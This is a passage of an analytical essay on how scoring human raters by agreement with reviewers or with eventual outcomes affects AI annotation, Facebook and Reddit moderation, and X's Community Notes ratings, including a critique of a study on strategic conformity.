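Developers also buy labels from outside companies that have their own reviewers. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study based on fieldwork at two annotation companies, found that annotators worked under at least two layers of control, reviewers and quality assurance analysts. Quality largely meant meeting the client's expectations, and annotators mostly settled doubts by asking their superiors. But they also repeatedly said that the labels were self-evident, and the labels clients wanted mostly matched what the annotators saw. On such items, an annotator would give the same label whether judging honestly or predicting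 the reviewer's verdict.

*Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study, describes a client that rejected finished work because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel. The guidelines had never asked for this, and the difference was hard to see in some images. The annotators' objections achieved nothing and earned them a reputation for laziness. An annotator who went through this would probably mark a boundary between grass and gravel on the next batch, even in images where she couldn't see one.

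*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) describes the habit more generally. Crowdworkers who get unclear instructions and have few useful ways to ask about them tend to judge from what they take to be the requester's standpoint instead of resolving the ambiguity. This is the clearest description in this literature of raters predicting the verdict. It also suggests that they predict it rather poorly, since they often know little about what the requester is trying to achieve.

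In a more recent arrangement, reviewers have tastes that a rater could learn. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), external annotators produced conversations for chatbots that look up documents before answering, and were paid per conversation. Internal annotators, who were paid by the hour, did most of the reviewing. One of them rejected a conversation partly for its "lack of diversity and flow". The paper warns that internal annotators may prefer their own conversations. If so, an external annotator could get more work accepted by imitating them, whether or not this made the conversations more useful for training.

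The newspaper article that Casilli reproduces is a September 2025 Guardian investigation of the contracted raters who score answers from Google's AI. It describes consensus meetings, in which raters who had scored the same answer differently had to agree on a score. One worker said that the more domineering rater prevailed. Raters in these meetings don't need to predict each other's scores, because they hear each other argue for them. If Google then counts the result as two raters agreeing, it loses the information that one of them thought otherwise, unless it keeps the scores from before the meeting.

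Many of these raters work for the contractor GlobalLogic. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. It also reported that GlobalLogic's employees had written a letter demanding better pay parity and job security. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, mentions media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had fired people who worked on Google's Gemini models. Companies dismiss contractors for many reasons, so the firings don't show that raters lose their jobs for disagreeing with reviewers.

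Contractors who trained AI through Uber, some of them on Google projects, described a lack of training and opaque dismissals in reporting that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted. Like the OpenAI contractors whose reviewers may not explain their suspicions, a worker who sees a colleague dismissed without explanation doesn't know which of her own judgements to change. She may become more cautious in general, which is harder to detect in the data than a preference for long answers.

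### Facebook's moderators

Reporters have described the scoring of content moderators in much more detail. The basic method is common across the industry. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the trade body for people who do this work, explains that companies regularly sample decisions and have someone review them again "to see if the first decision was correct", which treats the second decision as the right answer.

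*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) gives the fullest account of how this works day to day. It draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which employed about 1,000 people in Phoenix to moderate posts for Facebook. Facebook told its contractors to put "accuracy" above everything else, meaning the share of audited decisions that Facebook's own staff agreed with. The target was 95%, and the Phoenix site was at around 92% when Newton wrote.

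A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random for review by a quality assurance worker (QA) at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel. Full-time Facebook employees then audited some of the QA's decisions, and Miguel's score was based on both reviews. To get credit for a removal, he also had to pick the right reason from a list. "This number is fake," Miguel told Newton. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, his decision would count as correct.

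The second audit partly addresses his objection, because Facebook's staff, who are responsible for the policy, might correct a QA who regularly allows heroin sales. But they saw only a fraction of a sample that was itself about 4% of Miguel's work. They could also make the same mistake as the QA, just as the QA could make the same mistake as Miguel.

A sample this small makes the weekly score very noisy. Out of 55 decisions, two disagreements leave a moderator above 95% and three put him below it. If the QA would agree with 98% of all his decisions, he will still miss the target in about one week out of ten. If the QA would agree with only 92%, he will still meet the target by luck in about one week out of six. Newton's sources said that a moderator's job was at risk once he fell below 95%, so a single disputed post could put his job at risk.

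Moderators therefore argued over single posts. Persuading a QA to change his mind was known as "getting the point back". Cognizant banned moderators from lobbying QAs outside the appeals process, but two former QAs said it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, said moderators tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year, sometimes by waiting at his car, and that he began bringing a gun to work. A QA who gives way out of fear is conforming to the rater he is supposed to review.

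A year later, Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, reported similar fights at Cognizant's site in Tampa, and a general goal of 98%. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, summarising a later report by Newton, said that the Tampa site regularly missed that goal. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated there, estimated that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. At that rate, a moderator whom the QA first marked at 94% would end up at 98% and meet the target. Jeudy took this to show that the scores were never accurate, though it could also mean that the appeals process worked. But if he remembers correctly, the QAs were often wrong, either in their first verdict or in giving in, and both possibilities are reasons to doubt a score based on their verdicts.

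Moderators also could not easily predict what a QA would say. Facebook's guidelines came in a public version and a longer internal one. Moderators discussed cases among themselves and sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. Managers posted updates on an internal network that showed them out of order, and six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and a few hours later told them to leave it up, so a moderator trying to predict the QA's verdict would have had to guess which message the QA had read last.

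Valera Zaicev moderated Russian-language content in Dublin for a contractor called CPL. At first he worked in Facebook's own building, where he handled 60 to 80 items a day and could ask full-time employees who were experts on his region. "They were able to guide us and teach us," he told Barrett. CPL then moved him to another building, where his target rose to 350 a day and, he said, the trainers knew no more than he did. QAs also reviewed his work more intensively, and he squabbled with them daily. Without access to the experts, he could mainly learn what the QAs would mark as wrong, rather than what the policy meant.

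These witnesses have their own interests. Two former Dublin moderators, Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, told Barrett that CPL let them go because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Gray was suing CPL and Facebook, and a former Tampa moderator in the same report was suing Cognizant and Facebook. Facebook told Newton that such stories didn't reflect the daily experience of most contractors, and a Facebook vice president told Barrett that negative reports didn't match what he had seen on his visits. When Newton visited the Phoenix site, five volunteers, with their boss sitting beside them, told him they felt safe and supported.

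In both reports, the moderators argued a lot with QAs. If they had all learned to give the answers QAs wanted, there would have been fewer errors to dispute. But the disputes may only mean that the QAs were hard to predict. A moderator who loses an argument about one picture also knows what to do with similar ones, and neither Newton nor Barrett could track whether his later decisions changed.

### What Reddit's records add

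Reddit's moderators are mostly unpaid volunteers who run topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules in addition to the site's. The moderators have no accuracy target, so their records can't show how scoring changes behaviour, but the records do show how well a later verdict serves as a standard.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits. About one action in seven belonged to a case where moderators had made opposite decisions. Many of these cases were automatic removals that a human reversed, such as when a filter for racist words caught someone joking about being a "europoor". They also identified 11,587 pairs in which one human reversed another's decision, and the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average.

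The paper attributes this to a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct their less experienced colleagues. That may be too generous, because the paper treats the last action in each case as the right answer, which makes whoever acts last right by definition. Longer-serving moderators may just feel freer to overrule people. The paper's explanation has some independent support, since a language model given the subreddit's rules agreed with experienced moderators slightly more often than with inexperienced ones, but the difference works out at about three percentage points for a large gap in experience. The subreddits had also volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

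Moderators rarely disputed removals for bad formatting but disputed removals for trolling much more, presumably because whether a comment is trolling depends on what its writer meant. The best of six language models scored 0.61 on comments that humans hadn't disputed and 0.51 on comments they had disputed among themselves, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.5. The text of the disputed comments was little help in predicting the final decision, so a moderator scored on such cases would do better to know who the reviewer was.

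O'Herlihy and Català (2026), both Reddit employees, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that agreement is the wrong measure where written rules allow more than one decision. They tested an AI moderator on more than 193,000 past human decisions, without letting it act on the live site. A second AI model then checked whether each of the moderator's decisions followed from the written rules. On a sample representing ordinary traffic, the moderator scored 45.7% on F1, a standard measure of agreement with the humans, but the second model judged 92.3% of its decisions defensible. On a sample with more contested cases, the two figures were 54.3% and 87.3%.

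These gaps of 46.6 and 33 points overstate the case somewhat. F1 combines the share of the AI's removals that humans had also made with the share of human removals that the AI caught, so it gives no credit for posts that both approved. The paper reports 6,760 disagreements among the 19,899 decisions in the contested sample, which means the AI and the humans agreed on 66% of them. That still leaves a large gap, about 21 points, between plain agreement and defensibility. The auditor attributed only a fifth of the disagreements to AI errors. It also found that in about 6% of decisions, the AI and the human agreed but the rules didn't support them. Miguel's heroin sale would be one such case.

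The auditor is an AI model and might be lenient. When 121 people rated 30 of the cases, their ratings correlated reasonably well with its verdicts (0.66), but 30 cases is a small sample. If a company scored moderators on defensibility alone, they could probably do well by approving anything doubtful, because removing a post requires a rule that forbids it, while approving one requires only the absence of a clear violation. Consistent with this, the decisions in the paper's stress test that got past the auditor by stretching a real rule into a false justification were all approvals of posts that humans had removed.

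O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor examine 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large subreddit whose moderators have refined their rules for over a decade. The auditor examined the same decisions three times, each time with a different amount of detail about the rules. When it saw only the rules' titles, it found that the opposite decision would also have been defensible in 18.2% of cases. That fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and to 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and examples. Almost all of the change was in removals. If a company's raters and reviewers keep disagreeing, it could try explaining its rules before concluding that the raters are bad.

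### When predicting the reviewer is the job

There is a good defence of reviewer scores, which is that Facebook hires moderators to apply its rules. In January 2019, according to Newton, Facebook told them that "I hate all men" still broke the rules but that "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" no longer did. This distinction was right because Facebook had decided it, so Miguel couldn't have worked it out by thinking about hatred. He found "Autistic people should be sterilized" offensive, but he left it up, as his job required, because the policy didn't protect autism as it protected race and gender.

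Users also need consistency. Two people who post the same sentence should get the same treatment, whichever of Facebook's thousands of moderators sees it. No written policy covers every case, so someone must have the authority to decide the rest. A moderator who tries to predict that person's decision is doing what the company and its users need, so a score that rewards correct predictions measures the right skill.

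The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar claim about judges in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which O'Herlihy and Català cite on the ambiguity of rules. Hart imagined a game in which an official scorer applies a scoring rule and his rulings are final. If the score were simply whatever the scorer said, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", and the scorer would have no rule to consult. Like the scorer, a QA can't decide whether a post breaks the rules by predicting his own decision, so he has to look at the policy. The defence therefore covers a moderator who predicts a reviewer who is trying to apply the policy, but not a moderator who has noticed that his reviewer goes easy on well-written posts.

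The reviewer must also have the authority to interpret the policy. In Phoenix, the reviewer was another contractor, and managers discouraged moderators from taking questions to Facebook. Three former moderators told Newton about a team leader who decided that pictures of choking were acceptable unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Facebook's standards at the time didn't explicitly cover this. A moderator who followed the team leader's rule would have matched the decisions of colleagues in the same building, but perhaps not those of moderators elsewhere or what Facebook wanted.

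How well the defence applies depends on what the rater has to judge. It applies most easily to rules about what people may say after a break-up, because the company decides what is right.

A single mark often mixes questions of fact with questions of policy. Gray once deleted a picture of a baby with its eyes closed and its arms hanging limp, with an adult's foot pressing on its chest, as a violent death. The QA said there wasn't enough evidence that the baby was dead, marked Gray's decision as wrong, and the picture went back up. Facebook decides how much evidence of death its policy requires, and if Gray learned from this to demand more, he was learning his job. But whether the baby was dead doesn't depend on the policy or the QA's opinion. A moderator who reports that a baby is alive because his QA would say so gives Facebook no information about the baby. Choosing one reason from a menu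 combines the two answers, but a company could ask for them separately, score the policy answer against that of its policy interpreter, and check the factual one by other means.

The defence fails when a company wants to know what the rater herself likes, such as which of two replies she would rather receive, because no reviewer has the authority to correct her on that. It is often unclear whether this is what the company is asking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists as an open question whether professional raters told to follow a set of preferences follow those or their own values. A reviewer can fairly check a rater's work if the instructions tell her to prefer short replies, because she is then applying a policy, but not if they tell her to choose whichever reply she prefers.

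Some raters may not have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that identical content in one large dataset received ratings across the whole scale, and suggests that raters may not really care about routine facts or stock greetings. It notes that asking raters the same question again could identify the items on which their answers change. A rater who has no view loses nothing by giving the answer she expects from her reviewer, so reviewer scoring may affect these items most. The repeat test wouldn't reveal this effect, because a rater who predicts the same reviewer both times gives the same answer twice and appears to have a stable preference.

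*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that who the annotator is should be treated as a main variable in data quality instead of as noise. It recommends paying annotators by time instead of by the piece, and cites evidence that volunteers with direct experience of a subject label it better than ordinary crowdworkers. If that evidence is right, a reviewer without such experience could mark down the raters who know most, on factual questions as well as questions of taste.

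### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published experiment seems to have compared the labels of AI annotators or commercial moderators scored by a reviewer with a known bias with the labels of others who weren't. The testimony shows that many raters feel pressure to match their reviewers, but it can't show how many labels this changes or whether the changes make them better or worse. Raters who resent their scores may still label honestly, and others may gradually adopt the preferences of a reviewer they trust without thinking to mention it to a reporter.

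The closest controlled work is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). RLHF relies on an assumed formula for how people choose between, say, two clips of a program playing a game. They might pick the clip with the higher total score, or the one in which the program made fewer bad decisions. The paper tested whether people could be led to choose in line with one of these formulas by showing them the quantities it uses, training them to follow it, or rewording the question, and all three methods had an effect.

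So people who rate for AI research can learn to answer by somebody else's standard, but the strength of the effect is less clear. In the training experiment, the researchers discarded data from 19 of the 49 participants because they had done badly on a comprehension test or had chosen a clip with the worst possible ending. That removed nine of 19 people from the untrained group, nine of 19 from one trained group and only one of 11 from the other, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The researchers also taught participants the standard openly, whereas a rater who is predicting a reviewer's verdict has to infer the standard from corrections, and the reviewer may not be aware of it.

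Moderation companies may already have the records for a better test. Suppose Facebook's second audit shows that one QA is stricter about nudity than Facebook's own staff. If the moderators he reviews start to remove more nudity than moderators under other QAs, with no change in the policy, they are probably following him. For the comparison to work, moderators would need to stay with one QA for a while and receive the same mix of posts. The second condition might not be hard to meet, since Newton wrote that Miguel's posts arrived in no particular order.

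## Community Notes raters scored on the eventual outcome

Moderation companies rarely publish their records, but X, formerly Twitter, publishes the ratings behind its Community Notes. Volunteers write these short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm combines the ratings and decides which notes the public sees. X then scores each rater by whether their ratings matched the algorithm's decision. Because part of this scoring began on a known date, researchers can compare how people rated before and after it.

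### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the program converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then fits one equation to all the ratings. In the version described by Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, each rating is roughly

μ + b + i + f·g.

μ is a baseline for all ratings, and b is the rater's leniency, her tendency to mark notes helpful whatever they contain. Her viewpoint is f and the note's slant is g, so their product is positive when the note suits her side and negative when it suits the other. The note's intercept, i, measures how helpful raters find the note after the equation accounts for their leniency and viewpoint. The program places raters and notes along a line in whatever way best explains who agrees with whom, without being given the raters' politics.

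X shows a note under the post if the note's intercept is at least 0.4. A note with an intercept below −0.05 gets the status "Not Helpful", and any note in between stays hidden as "Needs More Ratings".

Suppose μ is 0.4 and the raters form two camps, with f at −1 and +1. If everyone marks a note helpful, its intercept is 0.6 and X shows the note. If only the first camp marks it helpful, the intercept is 0.1 and the note stays hidden, even when that camp has 70% of the raters. If everyone in the first camp marks a note helpful, about 60% of the second camp must do so too for the intercept to reach 0.4. The verdict is therefore not a majority vote, and X tells users that a note needs support from enough contributors "from different points of view".

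These figures leave out the real program's penalties on large values of every term. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints and slants. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, which makes a high intercept hard to get. X displayed only 10% of the 437,396 notes in the paper's data, which run from late 2022 to mid-2024.

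### How X scores the raters

X gives raters two scores, and the first determines whether their opinions count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the official guide as it stood in 2024, defines the rater helpfulness score as

(s − 10h) / t.

In a rater's score, t is the number of valid ratings she has made, and s is the number that matched the note's final status. The penalty term, h, is the number of times she marked a note helpful when other raters overwhelmingly considered it harassment or abuse. A rater with 32 matches out of 40 valid ratings scores 0.80 if h is 0 and 0.55 if h is 1.

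The cut-off is 0.66. The program first scores the notes using a broad set of raters, then scores them again using only those who pass. A rater must also have made at least ten ratings, at least one of them valid, and if she writes notes, she is excluded if too many of them are rated "Not Helpful". The raters who have matched past outcomes therefore determine later ones. If raters from one camp fall below the cut-off more often, the second round includes fewer of them, and the rest of that camp may find the next outcome harder to match.

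X has changed the program repeatedly. By 2025 it had added several rounds of reputation filtering and extra defences against abuse, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, but still used the test of agreement. A comment in a 2025 copy of the Community Notes code describes the cut-off as a minimum for "how often a rater must predict the eventual outcome".

The second score, Rating Impact, determines who may write notes. Twitter announced it in September 2022, when the programme was still called Birdwatch. New contributors would start at zero and could write once they reached five. According to the company's guide, as quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. The score falls when the rating is the opposite. Writers lose the right to write if at least three of their last five notes end up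 "Not Helpful". They can earn it back by rating notes, and some of them must reach five points above their current score, according to a comment in the Community Notes code.

If each match adds a point and each miss removes one, a rater who matches 90% of the time needs about six counted ratings to reach five points, while one who matches 60% of the time needs about 25. The extra ratings could discourage someone who joined mainly to write notes.

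### Why raters can forecast but not copy

A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received a status. Community Notes says it set the time limit because X releases all rating data after 48 hours. Without these conditions, a rater could get a perfect score by copying the statuses of old notes. Raters also can't look up how others rated a new note, so they have little opportunity for herding.

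A rater can still forecast a note's outcome from the post, its author, the note itself and the outcomes of thousands of earlier notes. The selection of notes she sees is also a clue. According to another page of the Community Notes guide, the tabs and alerts that send notes to raters favour promising ones, such as those from authors with positive Writing Impact. If these notes end up "Helpful" more often than "Not Helpful", a rater who wants points could do well by marking them all helpful without reading them.

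Suppose a rater's Rating Impact rises by one point when her rating matches a note's final status and falls by one point when it contradicts that status. If the note has a probability P of ending up "Helpful" and Q of ending up "Not Helpful", marking it helpful changes her Rating Impact by P − Q on average, and marking it not helpful changes it by Q − P. For example, a note about a faked shark photograph might have a 60% chance of ending up "Helpful" and a 10% chance of ending up "Not Helpful". A rater who dislikes the note would then lose half a point on average by rating it honestly and gain half a point by calling it helpful.

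She can also skip the note without losing points or explaining why, whereas Facebook's moderators had to decide on the posts they were given. A rater who wants points therefore has little reason to rate notes that split the two camps. If a note about an election has an 8% chance of ending up "Helpful" and a 4% chance of "Not Helpful", the best guess earns only 0.04 points on average, because the note will probably never get a status. She would do better to rate notes that are more likely to get one, such as those on shark photographs.

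A rater facing the 0.66 cut-off, like one who needs 75% agreement to keep her job, has to change only some of her ratings. For example, a rater who can forecast 90% of outcomes correctly but whose honest ratings match only 60% could reach 0.66 by switching her rating on about a fifth of the notes where her opinion differs from her forecast, or by skipping nearly three in ten of those notes. If she skips them, she adds no false ratings to the data, but X never learns that she disagreed with the outcome she expected.

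There is a good argument that X wants raters to forecast. According to Community Notes, the system gives more weight to people who are good at identifying which notes will be helpful to people with different points of view, so a rater who sets aside her party loyalties and asks whether the other side would accept a note is doing her job. She is like the moderator who predicts how Facebook would interpret its own policy, except that Facebook already has a policy for him to predict, while the Community Notes verdict is calculated from the ratings themselves. If most raters report what they expect others to accept, they are in the position of Keynes's newspaper competitors, and X learns less from the verdict about which notes people find helpful.

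### Ratings before and after Rating Impact

Alimohammadi and colleagues tested whether Rating Impact changed how people rated. They took the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and split them at 1 October 2022. The public data doesn't include the viewpoint scores, so they recomputed the scores for each week by running X's December 2022 code on all the ratings up to that point. They classed raters whose scores fell on the more populated side of zero as the majority and those on the other side as the minority.

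After the change, the majority's share of raters rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and the minority's fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The average minority rater was also closer to the centre, at 0.41 instead of 0.52, but the paper gives a margin of about 0.2 for each figure, so this difference may not mean much. The notes also moved towards the centre by a similarly small amount.

A change in who was rating could produce these figures, so the researchers compared raters who started before October with those who joined between October and January. Over about three months, the early raters moved towards the majority by an average of 0.049 on the viewpoint scale, while the newcomers barely moved.

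They also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after 1 October. For each rating, they multiplied the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant. The correlation between this product and the rater's mark fell from 0.792 in August and September to 0.525 from October to the end of December. When they randomly shuffled the ratings between the two periods, they almost never got a fall this large. The side a note was on had become a weaker predictor of the raters' marks, as one would expect if some had begun to rate with the outcome in mind.

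Before October, the first note on a post reached "Helpful" about 6% of the time, both for controversial topics, such as American politics, Covid and the war in Ukraine, and for other topics. Afterwards, the share rose to 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for the rest. A difference-in-differences estimate compares how much two groups changed, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. By this estimate, non-controversial topics gained 8.8 percentage points more than controversial ones in the first 12 weeks (95% interval 1.5 to 16.1) and 11.9 points more in weeks 13 to 26.

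Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Their total number of ratings didn't fall and may have risen slightly. This shift fits the incentive to rate notes that will get a status.

X's equation also became worse at predicting ratings. Its average squared error rose from 0.049 to 0.106 on the current week's ratings and from 0.093 to 0.163 on the following week's. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider all these changes consistent with strategic conformity, but they call the comparison of topics descriptive and say that it doesn't identify the mechanism.

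### A model of raters who compromise

To show how conformity could cause such changes, the paper models a rater who has a private opinion of a note and a guess at the eventual consensus. She dislikes departing from either, and the discomfort grows with the square of the distance. Her best report is

ρ × (her opinion) + (1 − ρ) × (her guess at the consensus).

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. If her opinion of a note is 0.2 and she expects a consensus of 0.8, she reports 0.38 when ρ is 0.7 and 0.56 when ρ is 0.4. The formula resembles Morris and Shin's, except that they derive each person's expectations from how the others behave, while this model allows the expected consensus to be anything.

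The theorems describe what the program would estimate from such reports as the numbers of raters and notes grow without limit. They assume that each rater rates a random selection of notes and that the average viewpoint is known. Every note's estimated intercept converges to its true value if everyone reports honestly, but at least one converges to a wrong value if raters partly conform.

A further theorem concerns the raters' viewpoints. Here the majority is on the positive side and c is the average viewpoint. The program's estimate of a rater's viewpoint f is, on average,

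w·f + (1 − w)·c,

where w is an average of ρ over the notes that gives the most slanted ones the most weight. Suppose c is 0.2 and w is 0.5. A rater whose real viewpoint is −0.1 gets an estimate of 0.05, so the program counts her as part of the majority. The same happens to everyone between −0.2 and 0. The minority seems to shrink although nobody has changed her mind, and a related result shows that controversial notes can seem less slanted than they are. X would then underestimate the disagreement that its algorithm is supposed to bridge.

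These theorems explain how conformity could distort the results, but they assume that raters conform. The distortion in a note's intercept depends on the gap between the consensus raters expect and the note's true helpfulness. If raters forecast that helpfulness accurately, mixing the forecast into their ratings distorts the intercept little and makes the ratings less partisan. The distortion becomes a problem when raters share a wrong idea of which notes will succeed, for instance that notes with an official-looking source always do.

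The model assumes that raters conform more as notes become more controversial, because the incentive to anticipate the outcome is "plausibly stronger" there. This fits the scoring rules poorly. When the camps disagree about a note, it usually gets no status, and then no rating of it counts towards the score. Raters therefore have more to gain from conforming on notes that are likely to succeed. On controversial notes, the rules give them much more reason to avoid rating than to misreport their opinions.

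The rise in prediction error is also odd evidence for this model. If ρ is the same for every note, the compromise reports still fit X's equation, with a different intercept for each note and smaller effects of viewpoint and leniency. The random part of each rater's opinion also shrinks. At a ρ of 0.5, ratings should therefore become easier to predict unless the errors in raters' guesses have more than three times the variance of the noise in their own opinions. The comparison is more complicated if ρ varies between notes, but something else may well have made the ratings harder to predict.

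### Did the scoring cause the change?

The study is observational, and Twitter changed several things that autumn. According to a footnote in the paper, Twitter relaxed the definition of "helpful" around the time of the rollout, which is why more notes of both kinds reached that status. The difference-in-differences estimate removes this effect only if the relaxation helped both kinds equally, and it may not have. A lower threshold helps notes that were just below the old one. If more of those were about films and storms than about elections, notes on non-controversial topics would gain more even if raters behaved as before.

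The raters changed too. When it announced Rating Impact, Twitter also said it would add larger groups of contributors more often and show notes to more people in the United States. The midterm elections and Elon Musk's takeover followed within weeks. New raters have short histories that make their ratings hard to predict, which could account for much of the extra error. Their arrival could also affect the viewpoint scores of raters who hadn't changed, because the program places each rater relative to everyone else.

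Following the same 1,202 people removes the newcomers from that comparison, but the notes these people rated could still have changed. If they rated fewer political notes after October, more of their ratings would have been on notes with little slant, such as a note on a storm. Viewpoint predicts little about how someone rates those notes, so the correlation could fall without anyone rating a given note differently. The study's other results suggest that raters did move away from controversial notes, so some of the fall from 0.792 to 0.525 probably reflects a change in which notes they rated.

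The comparison between early raters and newcomers is hard to interpret. The newcomers still had to earn the right to write notes, so they had the clearest reason to conform, but they were the group that didn't change. They may have conformed from their first day, leaving little room for change. Yet about half of them were on the minority side, compared with under a third of the early raters. That doesn't look like a group trying to match the majority, although many of these placements may be close to chance because a newcomer's viewpoint score rests on few ratings.

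The size of the early raters' movement is uncertain because it also depends on which version of X's code the researchers used. The minority's share of early raters fell by 6.6 points with the December 2022 code and by 3.0 points with the May 2025 code.

Rating Impact may not have been the first reward for matching, either. The guide has different rules on valid ratings for notes from before and after 18 May 2022, which suggests that some form of the rater helpfulness score could already have been in use by that summer, although X might have applied those rules to old notes later. If it was, raters were already under some pressure to conform in the months before October, and the study measures the effect of adding a second reward.

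The division into topics is also rough. The researchers classed notes about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer as controversial, and notes about climate change as non-controversial. Their main sorting method assigned the same topic as either of two language models only about 11% of the time. The overall pattern held under all three methods, and also when the researchers defined controversial notes by slant instead of topic, so it doesn't seem to result from how the notes were labelled.

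The best-supported finding is that raters, particularly minority raters, shifted their attention away from controversial notes. Several measures support this, and the rule gives raters an obvious reason to do it. It's less clear whether raters also misreported their opinions of the notes they did rate, because most of the evidence for that would look much the same if they had only chosen different notes.

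The public data would allow a sharper test. Ratings stop counting 48 hours after a note's creation, even if the note still has no status. Researchers could compare how minority raters mark such notes just before and just after that point. If they dissent more once their ratings no longer count, the scoring probably discourages dissent. Other people's ratings are released at the same moment, which complicates the comparison, but perhaps not badly, since few volunteers are likely to download the data before rating a note. Researchers could also compare new contributors who have four points with those who have just reached five. The two groups should be otherwise similar, but those with four points have more to gain from a match.

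### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Instead of scoring raters by agreement, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose fitting the ratings twice. The first fit uses X's usual equation to predict each rater's rating of each note. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted ratings, and the average of a rater's squared residuals measures how erratic she is. The second fit weights each rater by one divided by that average, so a rater whose average is half as large counts twice as much.

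The equation already accounts for a rater's leniency and viewpoint, so her ratings don't lose weight when she disagrees with the majority because of her politics. A strict conservative among liberals keeps her influence as long as she is consistent. Under the 0.66 rule, she could lose that influence if enough of the notes she rates receive a status she opposed.

The researchers tested this on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, using each week's fit to predict the following week's ratings. The average error was 5.7% lower than with X's unweighted equation, and the median error was 28% lower, so the method apparently improves typical predictions a lot but the worst ones only a little. The description of the test doesn't mention the 0.66 cut-off, so the test doesn't directly compare the two ways of choosing raters. It also measures how well the method predicts ratings, not necessarily how well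 it picks accurate notes. If raters were conforming during this period, the method got better at predicting conforming ratings.

A consistently biased rater can get a high weight under this scheme. Suppose a rater marks every note helpful without reading it. The equation treats her as extremely lenient, and her residuals reflect only how much the notes' intercepts differ. If the intercepts typically vary by 0.2, her average squared residual is about 0.04. The average error across all ratings in the months after October 2022 was 0.106, so she would get more than two and a half times the weight of a rater with that error. Her ratings contain no information about which notes are better, and giving them extra weight would make the notes look more alike than they are.

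Partisans can also score well, since the equation predicts that they will side with their camp. This may be harmless, because the same equation keeps most of their partisanship out of the note's intercept. A bias unrelated to left-right politics is more troublesome. If many raters like notes with lots of links, the program will count that taste as helpfulness, and raters who share it will have small residuals. If an epidemiologist marks down a popular note because it misreads a study, and the other raters don't know enough to see the error, her residual will be large and her ratings will carry less weight.

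The paper proves that the weighted estimate converges to each note's true helpfulness and is the most precise of its kind, but the proof assumes that raters report honestly. It leaves open how they would behave once they knew the rule. Raters could most safely keep their residuals small by giving the rating that the program predicts for them. A known conservative would then have a reason to rate like a typical conservative, and a rater near the centre to follow the consensus, much as she does now. It is therefore unclear whether the remedy protects independent judgement, although it does protect a minority viewpoint.

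### What happens once a note is visible

A rating generally doesn't count towards the rater's score once the note has a status, so ratings of displayed notes show how people behave when they can see the outcome and have little to gain by matching it. Chuai and colleagues examined the four hours before and after X first displayed each note. At the moment of display, the number of ratings rose by 39%, and the balance of upvotes over downvotes also rose.

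The researchers grouped raters by how similarly they and the note's author had rated other notes. After a note was displayed, similar raters and the large group in between became more supportive, while dissimilar raters became more negative. If people tended to follow a visible verdict, all three groups should have become more favourable, so display seems to attract opposition as well as agreement.

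These ratings may come from different people rather than from the same people changing their minds. A displayed note reaches a much larger audience, and people who strongly dislike it may rate it only because it is now public. The measure also subtracts downvotes from upvotes without dividing by the total, so it moves further from zero when more people rate, even if the mix of opinions stays the same.

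About 30% of displayed notes later lost their "Helpful" status and disappeared. Chuai and colleagues attribute much of this to polarised ratings after display. When they reran the algorithm without the dissimilar raters' later ratings, the estimated helpfulness of the vanished notes rose. But removing the most negative group will nearly always raise a score. Chance could be a simpler explanation for some of the disappearances. X displays a note when its estimated intercept passes 0.4, and an estimate based on few ratings will sometimes pass that threshold by luck. Further ratings would then bring it back down, even without a backlash.

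In some cases, people organised the opposition. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "Helpful" in about three hours. The account behind the claim had more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers and then asked them to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the note to lose its status, and people who had never rated before wouldn't have passed the minimum of ten ratings.

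Experienced raters who answered such an appeal would have risked little. A late rating can affect a note's status just as much as an early one, but it normally has no effect on the rater's own score. If the note returns to "Needs More Ratings", as this one did, the downvotes don't count against anyone. But if a note switches between "Helpful" and "Not Helpful", ratings made before the latest switch and within the 48-hour limit do count toward raters' scores. A rater who voted a displayed note down within two days would therefore gain a match if it ended up "Not Helpful".

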